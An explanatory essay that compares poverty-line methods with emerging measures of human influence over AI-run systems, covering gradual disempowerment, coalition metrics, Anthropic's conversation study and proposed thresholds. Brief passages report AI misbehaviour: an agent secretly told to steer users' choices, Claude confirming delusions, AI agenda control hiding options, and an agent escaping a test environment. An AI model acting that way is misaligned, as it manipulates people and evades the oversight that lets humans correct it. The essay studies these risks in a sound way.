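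Outside very poor countries, the floor does little to keep the societal line from falling. Greece lost 42 percent of its average income after 2009. If a country's median income fell by the same share from 20 dollars a day, its societal line would fall by 38 percent, from 11.15 to 6.95 dollars, and still be more than three times the floor. In a recession, a rich country therefore needs a fixed line beside the societal one, just as it does beside a relative one.

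### Higher costs or higher standards?

All these formulas base their slope on the higher poverty lines found in richer countries. The World Bank's explanation is that taking part in society costs more in a richer country. But Ravallion and Chen (2017), in *Welfare-Consistent Global Poverty Measures*, point out that richer countries may instead choose a more generous standard. National lines would rise with income under either explanation.

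The problem is easy to see with the welfare formula they used earlier, in which a person's welfare is ln Y − s ln M, where Y is the person's income and s is the weight on relative position. Suppose that a country also raises its standard of minimum welfare as it grows richer, and let n measure how fast. Its poverty line Z then follows

ln Z = constant + (s + n) ln M

Comparing national lines gives only the sum, s + n. If the sum is 0.8, s could be anywhere from zero to 0.8, with n making up the rest. The split matters a great deal for a global count, which should hold everybody to the same level of welfare and so should use a line that rises only with s. If a poor country has a line of 3 dollars, a country with four times its mean income would have a line of about 9.10 dollars. The line that secures the same welfare in the richer country as 3 dollars does in the poor one could be anywhere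 from 3 to 9.10 dollars, depending on s.

Ravallion and Chen therefore calculate two limits instead of a single line. The lower limit is a line fixed in real terms, which is correct if s is zero. The upper limit is a weakly relative line fitted to the national lines, which is correct if n is zero. Using about 1,500 household surveys from 150 countries, they found that global poverty fell between 1990 and 2013 at both limits, but more slowly at the upper one. At both limits, poor countries had more poverty than rich ones but were reducing it faster.

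Those conclusions hold wherever the truth lies between the limits, so they are more robust than conclusions based on one hybrid line. But the limits themselves could be wrong. If very poor people benefit from having better-off neighbours, as the study from Malawi suggested, s could be slightly negative for them and the fixed line would not be a true minimum. The upper limit also depends partly on a convention. For every rich country in the data except the United States, Ravallion and Chen used 60 percent of the median as the national line. That line rises with income whether or not needs do, and so does the 50 percent line they also tested.

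They also redefined M as a mean that gives richer people less weight. They argue that people do compare themselves with the rich, but less than with others, and they found that this kind of mean explained national lines best. In the five-person example, weighting the incomes from lowest to highest by 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 25 gives a mean of 8.64 dollars. If the richest person's income rises from 60 to 160 dollars, the weighted mean rises by a little under half, to 12.64 dollars, while the ordinary mean doubles.

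The same uncertainty underlies an objection to any global line that varies by country. Pritchett and Viarengo insist that a global line should treat people equally, wherever they were born or live. Under the societal line, someone with 5 dollars a day is poor in a country with a median of 10 dollars but not in a country with a median of 5. This is unequal treatment if rich countries merely have more generous standards. But if life costs more there, the two people are not equally well off, and the fixed line treats them unequally.

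### Two lines in one index

Decerf keeps the same poverty lines but changes how much weight each poor person gets. In 2015, 29 percent of people in both Bangladesh and Colombia were below the societal line, which was 2.40 dollars a day in Bangladesh and 5.50 dollars in Colombia. But 15 percent of Bangladeshis were below the extreme poverty line, then 1.90 dollars, compared with 5 percent of Colombians. Counting everyone below the societal line equally gives a Bangladeshi living on 1.50 dollars a day the same weight as a Colombian living on 5.40.

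The poverty gap can make this worse. A Bangladeshi living on 1.80 dollars a day is 25 percent below Bangladesh's line, and a Colombian living on 3 dollars a day is 45 percent below Colombia's. The poverty gap therefore gives the Colombian almost twice as much weight, even though the Colombian's income buys two-thirds more.

Decerf starts from a few basic requirements, such as that poverty must fall when a poor person's income rises while the median and other poor people's incomes stay the same. Among indices that add up individual contributions, only those Decerf calls "hierarchical" meet all the requirements. In these indices, anyone below the fixed line adds more to measured poverty than anyone who is only below the moving line, whatever country each lives in.

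A crude index of this type would count each person below the fixed line as 1 and each person between the two lines as a fraction,

(z_r − y) / (z_r − z_a)

This weight is close to 1 just above the fixed line and 0 at the moving one. If people between the lines counted for half on average, poverty would be 22 percent in Bangladesh and 17 percent in Colombia. Among the five people, with lines of 2.15 and 6.15 dollars, person 1 counts as 1 and person 2 as 0.54, which makes the index 31 percent. After the boom, the index falls to 23 percent because person 1 has risen above the fixed line, a change that the headcount at the societal line did not reflect. The slump still lowers the index, to 20 percent, because the moving line falls.

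Giving priority to the poorest also affects the long-run trend in measured poverty. Decerf cites later work with Mery Ferrando in which they found that poverty in the developing world halved between 1990 and 2015, even after allowing for relative poverty.

Most economists want an index under which moving money from a poor person to an even poorer one never increases poverty. Decerf proves that no hierarchical index can guarantee this when the two lines cross, as they do in the societal line. In a country with a median of 2.10 dollars, the two lines are 2.15 and 2.20 dollars, so the crude index has to drop from 1 to 0 within five cents. Someone with 2.19 dollars counts as 0.2 of a person. If that person gives 4 cents to someone with 1 dollar, the giver counts as 1, the receiver still counts as 1, and measured poverty rises by 0.8 of a person. At a median of 10 dollars, where the lines are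 4 dollars apart, the same gift raises it by only a hundredth of a person.

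## What existing indicators of human influence over AI-run systems measure

All the poverty measures described so far add up incomes, which surveys record in a common unit. Human influence is the degree to which people can shape, correct or reverse what a system such as an economy or a state does. It has no common unit, and researchers have only recently begun trying to measure it. Much of this work responds to a concern that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call "gradual disempowerment" in *Position*.

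Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, ideas spread only if people repeat them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even people without a vote have some influence, because they can stop working or cooperating. If AI systems take over most of the labour and thinking, this influence weakens, and elections and consumer choice may come to matter less. A loss in one system can also cause losses in others, for example if AI-run firms use their wealth to shape legislation. All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power. Each step could be a sensible decision to save time or money, yet they think the combined loss could become impossible to reverse.

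### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The same paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. It is relative when people keep or gain resources but their share of influence falls, and absolute when they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but AI systems direct a rising share of production and spending | People cannot afford food, land or energy, because AI-run firms outbid them |
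| Culture | People have plenty to read and watch, but AI systems create and select most of it | The culture harms people or leaves them unable to understand their own situation |
| State | Services work well, but citizens can no longer change what the government does | The state no longer protects people's safety or basic rights |

The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is very close to the one between relative and absolute poverty. Under relative disempowerment, humanity would be like people on benefits during the Irish boom, who became better off but fell behind richer households. AI systems would take the place of those households.

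The parallel with poverty lines is inexact because absolute and relative poverty are both measured on one scale, income. Absolute disempowerment concerns what people receive, while relative disempowerment concerns what they can affect. A generous state could give its citizens everything they need while leaving them no influence over it. Influence is also more competitive than income. Everyone's purchasing power can grow at once, but when people and AI systems vote on the same question, one side's share of the voting weight can grow only if the other's shrinks.

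### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The economic indicators include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. One cultural indicator is the share of widely consumed content that AI creates. For the state, they suggest tracking the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it.

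Most of these indicators would have to be built from scratch, but labour's share of income already has a long record. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share of nonfarm business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The share was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 53.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

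As a measure of influence, labour's share of output is ambiguous in the same way as a relative poverty line. If output doubles while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, workers' total pay still rises by half. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the share itself matters, as it would if employers listened to workers only to the extent that the employers depended on them.

Labor's share of income began falling well before modern AI, and what workers lose goes to owners of capital, who are mostly people too. So far, the decline has reflected a shift of income between groups of people. It would indicate a loss of human influence only if the owners also stopped directing what their firms do, which the share does not measure.

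### Who can carry a vote

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, use the mathematics of group decisions to analyse influence in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from the premise that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making. Their basic concept is a decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. They propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small a minimal coalition is, and who belongs to it.

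On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Size | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If the company abolishes two seats because software has taken over their work, a decision takes two people instead of three. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. If the company gives the two seats to AI systems instead, which they call AI enfranchisement, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same and only their composition changes. The three remaining people can still win a vote without the AI systems, but only if they all agree. After one more replacement, the people need at least one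 AI vote to win, while the AI systems can win on their own.

Even composition can understate the shift. If the two AI systems in the third row run on the same model and always vote alike, they win whenever one person agrees with them, while two people who agree still need a third vote.

Moon and Boudreaux's third pathway is agenda control. Suppose the board still has five human members, but an AI system picks two of ten proposals for them to vote on. A measure based only on the vote would show no change. But three members could adopt one of the other eight proposals only if the AI system put it on the agenda, so the AI system belongs to every coalition that can adopt one of those eight. In RAND's interview with Boudreaux, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

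The model also has a formal end state, in which there is only one minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. This describes an all-powerful AI system, but also a human dictator, or a committee of five people that must be unanimous, since its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. Whether the end state is alarming depends on who is in the coalition, which is the third metric.

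Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to regain power from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

They also call for minimum human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They do not give a number, because they think it should depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. In the example, a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person allows the board with two AI systems and forbids the one with three. A rule that people must form a majority of every decisive coalition forbids both, because two AI systems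 and one person can carry a vote on either board.

These metrics work best where there are formal votes. In most organisations, people approve or reject recommendations, and it is less clear who could overrule whom. For such cases, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

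### A week of conversations

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has collected the most direct evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

The study defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows someone's real values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects. One model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each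 kind of distortion.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | A user hands over moral judgement systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality.

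The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users who said they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

A language model produced the ratings, and the check on them was fairly lenient. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, random ratings would be that close more than 60 percent of the time.

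The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If the number of software development conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall by more than a quarter without anyone becoming less dependent on Claude.

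Moderate and severe potential seems to have increased between late 2024 and late 2025. This comparison had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. The increase could therefore reflect a change in who sends ratings, and the study does not establish the cause.

The study by Sharma and colleagues measures something quite different from what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues point out that, by their definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on his own values can be empowered. If AI systems ran the whole economy, citizens who understood this perfectly and lived by their own values would not count as disempowered either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two concerns could still be linked, because people who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If the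 output of these assisted workers no longer reflects their own values, much of the economy won't reflect them either.

### Who leads the research

Nobody has produced a general figure for the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but Anthropic has published a similar measure for its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out, on six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude reviewed how staff and AI had carried out each type of task,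 and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

At the level where an AI system leads the work, it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. People can still make the major decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that AI companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to go ahead with large projects or release a model.

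One proposal is to measure decisions more directly. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and report any that an AI system made anyway. They would also disclose how much computing power AI systems can use for experiments of their own choosing. To test whether human approval is an effective check, a company could mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and count how many of the flawed ones its staff reject.

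That last test addresses the possibility that people simply accept what they are offered, a weakness in any count of human decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people used an AI agent that had secretly been told to favour one option, and they chose that option 86 percent of the time. The agent's influence depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, but a record of who signed off would have shown every choice as a person's.

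### Counts, shares, capacities and opinions

Like poverty measures, these indicators differ in what they count, and few of them come with a line.

| Indicator | Type | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Share | None |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Share | None |
| Number and size of decisive coalitions | Count, describing a capacity | A formal end state |
| People in decisive coalitions | Share, describing a capacity | A minimum proposed, without a number |
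| Severe disempowerment potential | Share of conversations | For each conversation, but not for society |
| AI research led by Claude | Share | None, though the scale ends at full autonomy |
| Flawed AI proposals that people reject | Share, testing a capacity | None |
| Expert ratings of lost human agency | Opinion | None |

The expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that includes loss of human agency among its risks. One anonymous respondent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from this risk at 10 percent if present practice continues and 5 percent with low-cost precautions. These estimates are forecasts of harm, so they could change even if people's present influence stayed the same.

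Researchers could also ask people whether they feel in control, but people who lose influence may get used to it and still say yes, just as people whose incomes fall may say they need less. Anthropic's users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them remained satisfied.

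### Use is not the same as lost influence

Many proposed indicators measure how much people use AI, but heavy use can increase a person's influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code and may be able to build far more of what they want than before. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that AI advice can give people access to expertise they could not otherwise afford, so the effect of delegating depends on who delegates and what they would have done without AI.

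A high share of automated decisions can also earn a company a better rating. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for rating businesses, gives a company 1 point if people make all its recurring decisions and 9 if it has fully automated more than 55 percent of them. An observer worried about disempowerment would rank the same companies in the opposite order.

Some measures are meant to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in 52 percent of work on Claude's website, people worked on a task with Claude rather than handing it over, down from 57 percent a year earlier. This share is more informative than a count of users, but it does not show who has influence. Handing over a translation gives up little influence, and a person who discusses a major decision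 with Claude at length may still end up following its advice.

The online post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do, and testing whether they approve its decisions without thinking. It also warns against equating influence with the number of things a person could do, since someone given a remote control for the universe doesn't gain much power if they don't know what the buttons do.

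### No agreed unit

A harder problem is deciding what to count. Suppose a retailer's AI system sets 999,999 prices in a year, and the retailer's board makes one decision, to close half the shops. The AI has made 99.9999 percent of the decisions, but few people would say it has that share of the influence. Counting only "major" decisions helps, but someone then has to define "major", and the definition they choose could change the result.

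Ratios of human to AI effort have the same defect. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous problem in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced text that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. The human contribution was close to zero when measured by volume, but that measure leaves out the choice of problem.

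Vote share does not measure influence. If two people each hold 49 percent of a company's shares and an AI system votes the remaining 2 percent, any two of the three can form a majority, so the AI system belongs to as many minimal majority coalitions as either person. Coalition metrics handle this case well, but they cannot be used to add influence over a company to influence over a language or a parliament.

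Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but treat this as shorthand because no agreed measure exists. They add that deciding which kinds of influence count is a moral judgement. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about measuring AI's place in the economy, because investment, business use, robots, electricity demand and jobs belong to separate sets of statistics. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, sets out to publish several indicators side by side for the economy, culture and society. This avoids arbitrary weights, but readers have to weigh the indicators themselves if they move in different directions.

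### Doubts about the gradual scenario

Some critics doubt that human influence will decline in the way these indicators are meant to detect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. In these scenarios, societies slide into catastrophe with little opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks, some caused by the mere expectation of powerful AI.

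This is a good reason to doubt that influence would decline smoothly, but measurement can still be useful. People can organise against a loss of influence only if they notice it, and a published indicator might help them notice. If enough people resisted as a result, the indicator would stop falling, and the earlier warning could look mistaken.

The online forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' theory depends on institutions being responsive enough today to correct their own mistakes. If Kulveit and colleagues have overestimated that responsiveness, people have less influence to lose than the theory assumes. Existing data cannot settle whether they have, because labour's share of income, recorded since 1947, measures influence only indirectly, and Anthropic's research index goes back only to February 2026.

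## What each kind of line would show about human influence

Most indicators of human influence have no line, meaning a level below which people should start to worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) leaves open which thresholds matter and notes that the question is hard partly because many of the systems to be measured have no external reference point. Poverty researchers had a similar problem, and a simple case is enough to test their solutions on influence.

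### An agency that grows tenfold

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a city agency issues permits, allocates housing and awards contracts. Its officials make 900 of its 1,000 consequential decisions a year, and AI systems make the other 100. Some years later, the agency makes 10,000 such decisions a year, and officials make 1,500 of them. The officials now make two-thirds more decisions than before, but their share of the total has dropped from 90 to 15 percent.

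| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Decisions by people | 900 | 1,500 |
| Fixed floor of 600 | Met | Met |
| Minimum share of 50 percent | Met (500 needed) | Not met (5,000 needed) |
| Hybrid: 600, or 300 plus a fifth of all decisions if that is more | Met (600 needed) | Not met (2,300 needed) |
| Listed decisions that people can overturn | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 on the old list, 120 of 300 on a new one |

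The officials have gained in absolute terms and lost in relative ones, as benefits did in Ireland during its boom. In the later year, the officials are 70 percent short of the minimum share but only 35 percent short of the hybrid threshold.

### A floor of 600 decisions

A fixed floor is easy to understand, and nobody can lower it by pointing out that times have changed. It also preserves skills that people would lose without practice. If an official has to make about 20 of these decisions a year to stay competent, a floor of 600 a year keeps 30 officials in practice, however much work AI systems do. Those officials could then do the job if the systems fail or the city wants the work back.

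But how many officials are enough depends on the size of the system. If each official makes 20 decisions a year, the agency has 45 officials at first and 75 later. To take over all the AI systems' work, each official would have to make about two more decisions a year at first and 113 more later. The agency meets the floor in both years, even though taking back the work has gone from easy to nearly impossible.

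The officials might not need to take back all 10,000 decisions a year. The city once managed with 1,000, and it could do so again if the other 9,000 are conveniences, but not if it has since reorganised itself around them, as American towns did around the car. A fixed floor is therefore enough only as long as the city can still run on 1,000.

A floor can also give a false alarm. If the city abolishes most permits, the agency might make only 400 decisions a year, 360 of them by people. That is well below the floor of 600, even though people still make 90 percent of the decisions and the AI systems have gained no influence.

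The United States and China may have agreed on a floor of this kind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a meeting in November 2026, at which he said the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This minimum does not change as AI systems improve. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect it. That is the best argument for a fixed floor here, because a minimum that depended on what the other side's systems could do would weaken just when the pressure to automate was greatest.

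Bessent also described the agreement more broadly, as covering any military decision that AI makes. The narrow version covers far less, and someone has to decide what counts as "major". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

A requirement that a human be "involved" has the same weakness as a poverty line that nobody adjusts for inflation. An officer who approves 10 operations in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, while one who approves 1,000 has about 29 seconds. Both satisfy a rule of one human per operation, but the second can hardly do more than press a button. To keep its real value, the requirement would need something like a price index, perhaps a minimum amount of time and information for each decision.

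### A share of at least half

The case for a minimum share starts with the fact that influence is competitive. If AI systems make most of the decisions about who gets housing, it matters little that officials make more decisions than before. Kulveit and colleagues' point about institutions needing people also supports a minimum share. They cite research on "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can distribute money generously and still become less responsive to their citizens. Citizens could even pay more in tax while the state came to need it less.

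They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They describe a similar contrast for Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but these cultures remain marginal within modern states, which a count of artworks or audiences would not show.

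One weakness of a share is that it depends on how the agency counts. If its software starts logging each AI decision as ten separate steps, the AI total goes from 8,500 to 85,000 and the human share falls from 15 percent to under 2, even though nobody has gained or lost any control over the city.

A more serious objection is that people may want to delegate. Residents may prefer to get a parking permit in a minute rather than a month, and officials may be glad to spend their time on difficult cases. If so, a human share of 15 percent may only show that the agency has found a good use for its software. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some of these changes could be welcome. They write that a culture made mostly by AI is not obviously bad in itself, though people would be much less able to steer it. They also leave open the question of how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from the displacement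 of human influence.

They also give a reason to be careful about inferring consent from delegation. Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose business to firms that don't, so each firm may delegate even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The same could happen to cities. If a neighbouring city approves new factories in a day, a city whose officials take a month may automate its approvals to avoid losing the factories. Its decision would be voluntary, but it wouldn't show that residents were happy with the result.

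A falling share is therefore better evidence that something needs investigating than that people have been wronged. The 50 percent line could trigger a review of whether residents still approve of the arrangement and are able to end it. The line would be harder to defend as a legal minimum, because the agency would have to give officials thousands of routine decisions that nobody wants them to make.

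### Relative to other people or to the whole system

A relative poverty line compares people with one another. Applying the same method to influence would mean giving each person a score for influence, setting a line at 60 percent of the median and counting the people below it. This method would not detect a shift of influence from people to AI systems.

The table uses invented scores for five people. It assumes that influence has a common unit, which in reality it does not.

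| | Nearly equal | Unequal | Unequal, then halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's scores | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 10, 8, 6, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1 |
| AI systems' score | 1 | 1 | 15.5 |
| Line at 60 percent of the median person | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| People below it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| People's share of all influence | 97% | 97% | 48% |

Between the first two columns, some people gain influence at the expense of others. The number below the median line rises from zero to two, but the five people together still have 97 percent of the influence. In the last column, each person has lost half their influence to the AI systems. The same two people are below the line, because the line has halved too. Only the human share of the whole system's influence shows the change, and it has fallen below the 50 percent minimum.

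The two meanings of "relative" are relevant to different concerns. According to Kulveit and colleagues, much of the existing debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. The median line is relevant to that concern. Their own concern is that people may effectively hand over power to AI systems, and measuring this requires including those systems in the denominator.

The median line is unreliable even for the first fear. Suppose one person has an influence score of 25 and the other four have 1 each. The median is 1, so the line is 0.6 and nobody is below it, although one person has 86 percent of all human influence. Counting the people below the median line therefore cannot distinguish equality from a population in which everyone except the ruler is equally powerless. The share of influence held by the most influential person, or by the top 1 percent of a large population,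 would show the difference.

The choice of meaning can also reverse a judgement about policy. A rule that gave every citizen an equally capable AI adviser might reduce inequality of influence among people and so lift some above the median line. The same rule would reduce people's share of influence in the whole system if the advisers came to make most of their users' decisions.

### A floor that rises

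The two simplest thresholds become implausible as the agency grows. A floor of 600 decisions requires officials to make 6 percent of the total when the agency makes 10,000, but would require only 0.6 percent if it made 100,000. A minimum share of 50 percent requires officials to make 5,000 of the 10,000 decisions, more than five times as many as they made at the start, even though most of the new decisions are made only because AI reduced the effort they take.

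The hybrid threshold lies between the other two. It stays at 600 until the agency makes 1,500 decisions a year, then rises by one for every five additional decisions. The city can therefore meet it while handing over most of the new work, as long as officials do some of it. In the example, officials took on only 600 of the 9,000 new decisions, or one in fifteen. If they had taken on one in five, they would have made 2,700 decisions in the later year and met the threshold of 2,300.

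This seems a reasonable compromise, but the result depends heavily on the choice of one-fifth. With one-tenth, the officials would need 1,300 decisions and would pass with 200 to spare. The result changes at 12 percent, and nothing about the agency shows whether the right figure is above or below that.

Economists had the same difficulty with hybrid poverty lines, but they could fit the slope to hundreds of national lines. No comparable data exist for human influence. If cities or countries adopted minimum levels of human participation, the levels would probably rise with the amount of automated work, and it would be hard to tell why. Larger systems may need more supervision to stay equally safe, or residents may demand a higher standard. Ravallion and Chen could not separate the corresponding explanations for poverty lines either.

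A hybrid threshold also becomes more like a minimum share as the system grows, so it has the same counting problem. If the software logs each AI decision as ten steps, the total is 86,500 and the threshold rises from 2,300 to 17,600.

### Decisions that people can overturn

The city could instead start from what people need to control. Its residents would list 200 decisions that someone must be able to reverse no matter who made them, such as evicting a family, closing a school or cutting off a household's water.

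At first people can overturn 180 of the 200 decisions. Some years later they can overturn only 120. By then the agency has gained new powers, and the residents have added 100 decisions to the list, such as whose electricity to cut off first in a shortage. People can't overturn any of these. The score is 60 percent on the old list and 40 percent, or 120 out of 300, on the new one.

The old list shows that people can no longer reverse 60 decisions they once could. The new list shows that the agency also does important things that people never had a check on. Comparing 90 percent at the start with 40 percent at the end would combine these two facts.

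This design handles the objection about delegation best. Residents can leave parking permits and even housing decisions to the software, as long as they can correct the decisions that matter. Splitting a decision into ten log entries doesn't change the score.

It still needs a pass mark, which the list does not include. If every item is essential, the agency failed from the start, because people could not overturn 20 of the items. If 80 percent is enough, the agency passed at first but later fails on both lists.

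It is harder to find out whether people can overturn a decision in practice. An appeal that takes two years is of little use to an evicted family, and an official who has the right to reverse a decision may no longer understand the case well enough to do so. The reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend therefore requires an organisation to have kept the expertise, the institutional knowledge and the ways for people to deliberate, as well as the formal powers.

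The agency could run such a test as a yearly drill. An outside panel would pick 20 listed decisions at random, order officials to reverse them and see which reversals took effect within a month. About 18 should succeed if people could overturn 90 percent of decisions, and about 8 if they could overturn 40 percent. A sample that small could not detect a change of a few percentage points, but it would easily show a drop from 90 to 40 percent. Some decisions, such as demolishing a building, would need a simulated case.

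The list must also consist of powers rather than goods. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments which supported their citizens with AI-produced wealth would gain economic leverage over people who no longer had any over the state. They compare the worst outcome to the life of cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed but have no influence over the system that keeps them. A basic-needs budget for food, housing and electricity would not show this loss of influence as long as people still received those goods.

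### A decline too slow for the alarm

It may seem safer to watch for sudden changes than to argue about levels. Suppose that the city sets an alarm to sound whenever the human share of decisions falls by a fifth or more in a year. The share starts at 90 percent and shrinks by 15 percent of its value every year. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Year | Human share of decisions | Fall from the year before |
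|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | |
| 1 | 76.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 15% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 15% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 15% |
| 8 | 24.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 15% |

People lose four-fifths of their share without setting off the alarm, because it compares each year's share only with the previous year's, which has also been falling. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human role in decisions over long periods because no single change looks catastrophic.

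Measuring the fall in percentage points would not help. An alarm set at 12 points would go off in the first year, when the share falls by 13.5 points, and never again, because each fall is smaller than the last. The decline would appear to slow even though people kept losing the same fraction of what they had left.

An alarm that compares each year with the starting level would sound in year 2, when the share drops below 72 percent. An alarm set at the 50 percent minimum would sound in year 4. But the first alarm would keep sounding every year, and people may ask for a new base year to make it informative again. If the city reset the base to 39.9 percent in year 5, the alarm would not sound again until year 7. The British government similarly reset its absolute poverty rate when it moved the base year, though it had a better reason.

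A fixed line can also reveal a problem too late, because absolute gains come before absolute losses. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. An observer who compared wages with a fixed line would see improvement for years while the share of tasks left to people shrank. By the time wages fell below the line, workers would have little bargaining power left to respond.

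A falling share of tasks does not prove that a collapse will follow, because people have moved on to new kinds of work in the past. But if the model is right, tracking the share gives people more time to act than tracking the wage does.

### A moving limit on AI capability

The thresholds so far set a minimum for people. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of 30 November 2026 by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for upper limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people.

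These limits would move. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The argument for letting the limit move is that the danger depends on the gap between AI systems and the people who supervise them. A fixed limit could prevent labs from building systems that people had since learned to control. OpenAI also wants the limits to apply to all labs, so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

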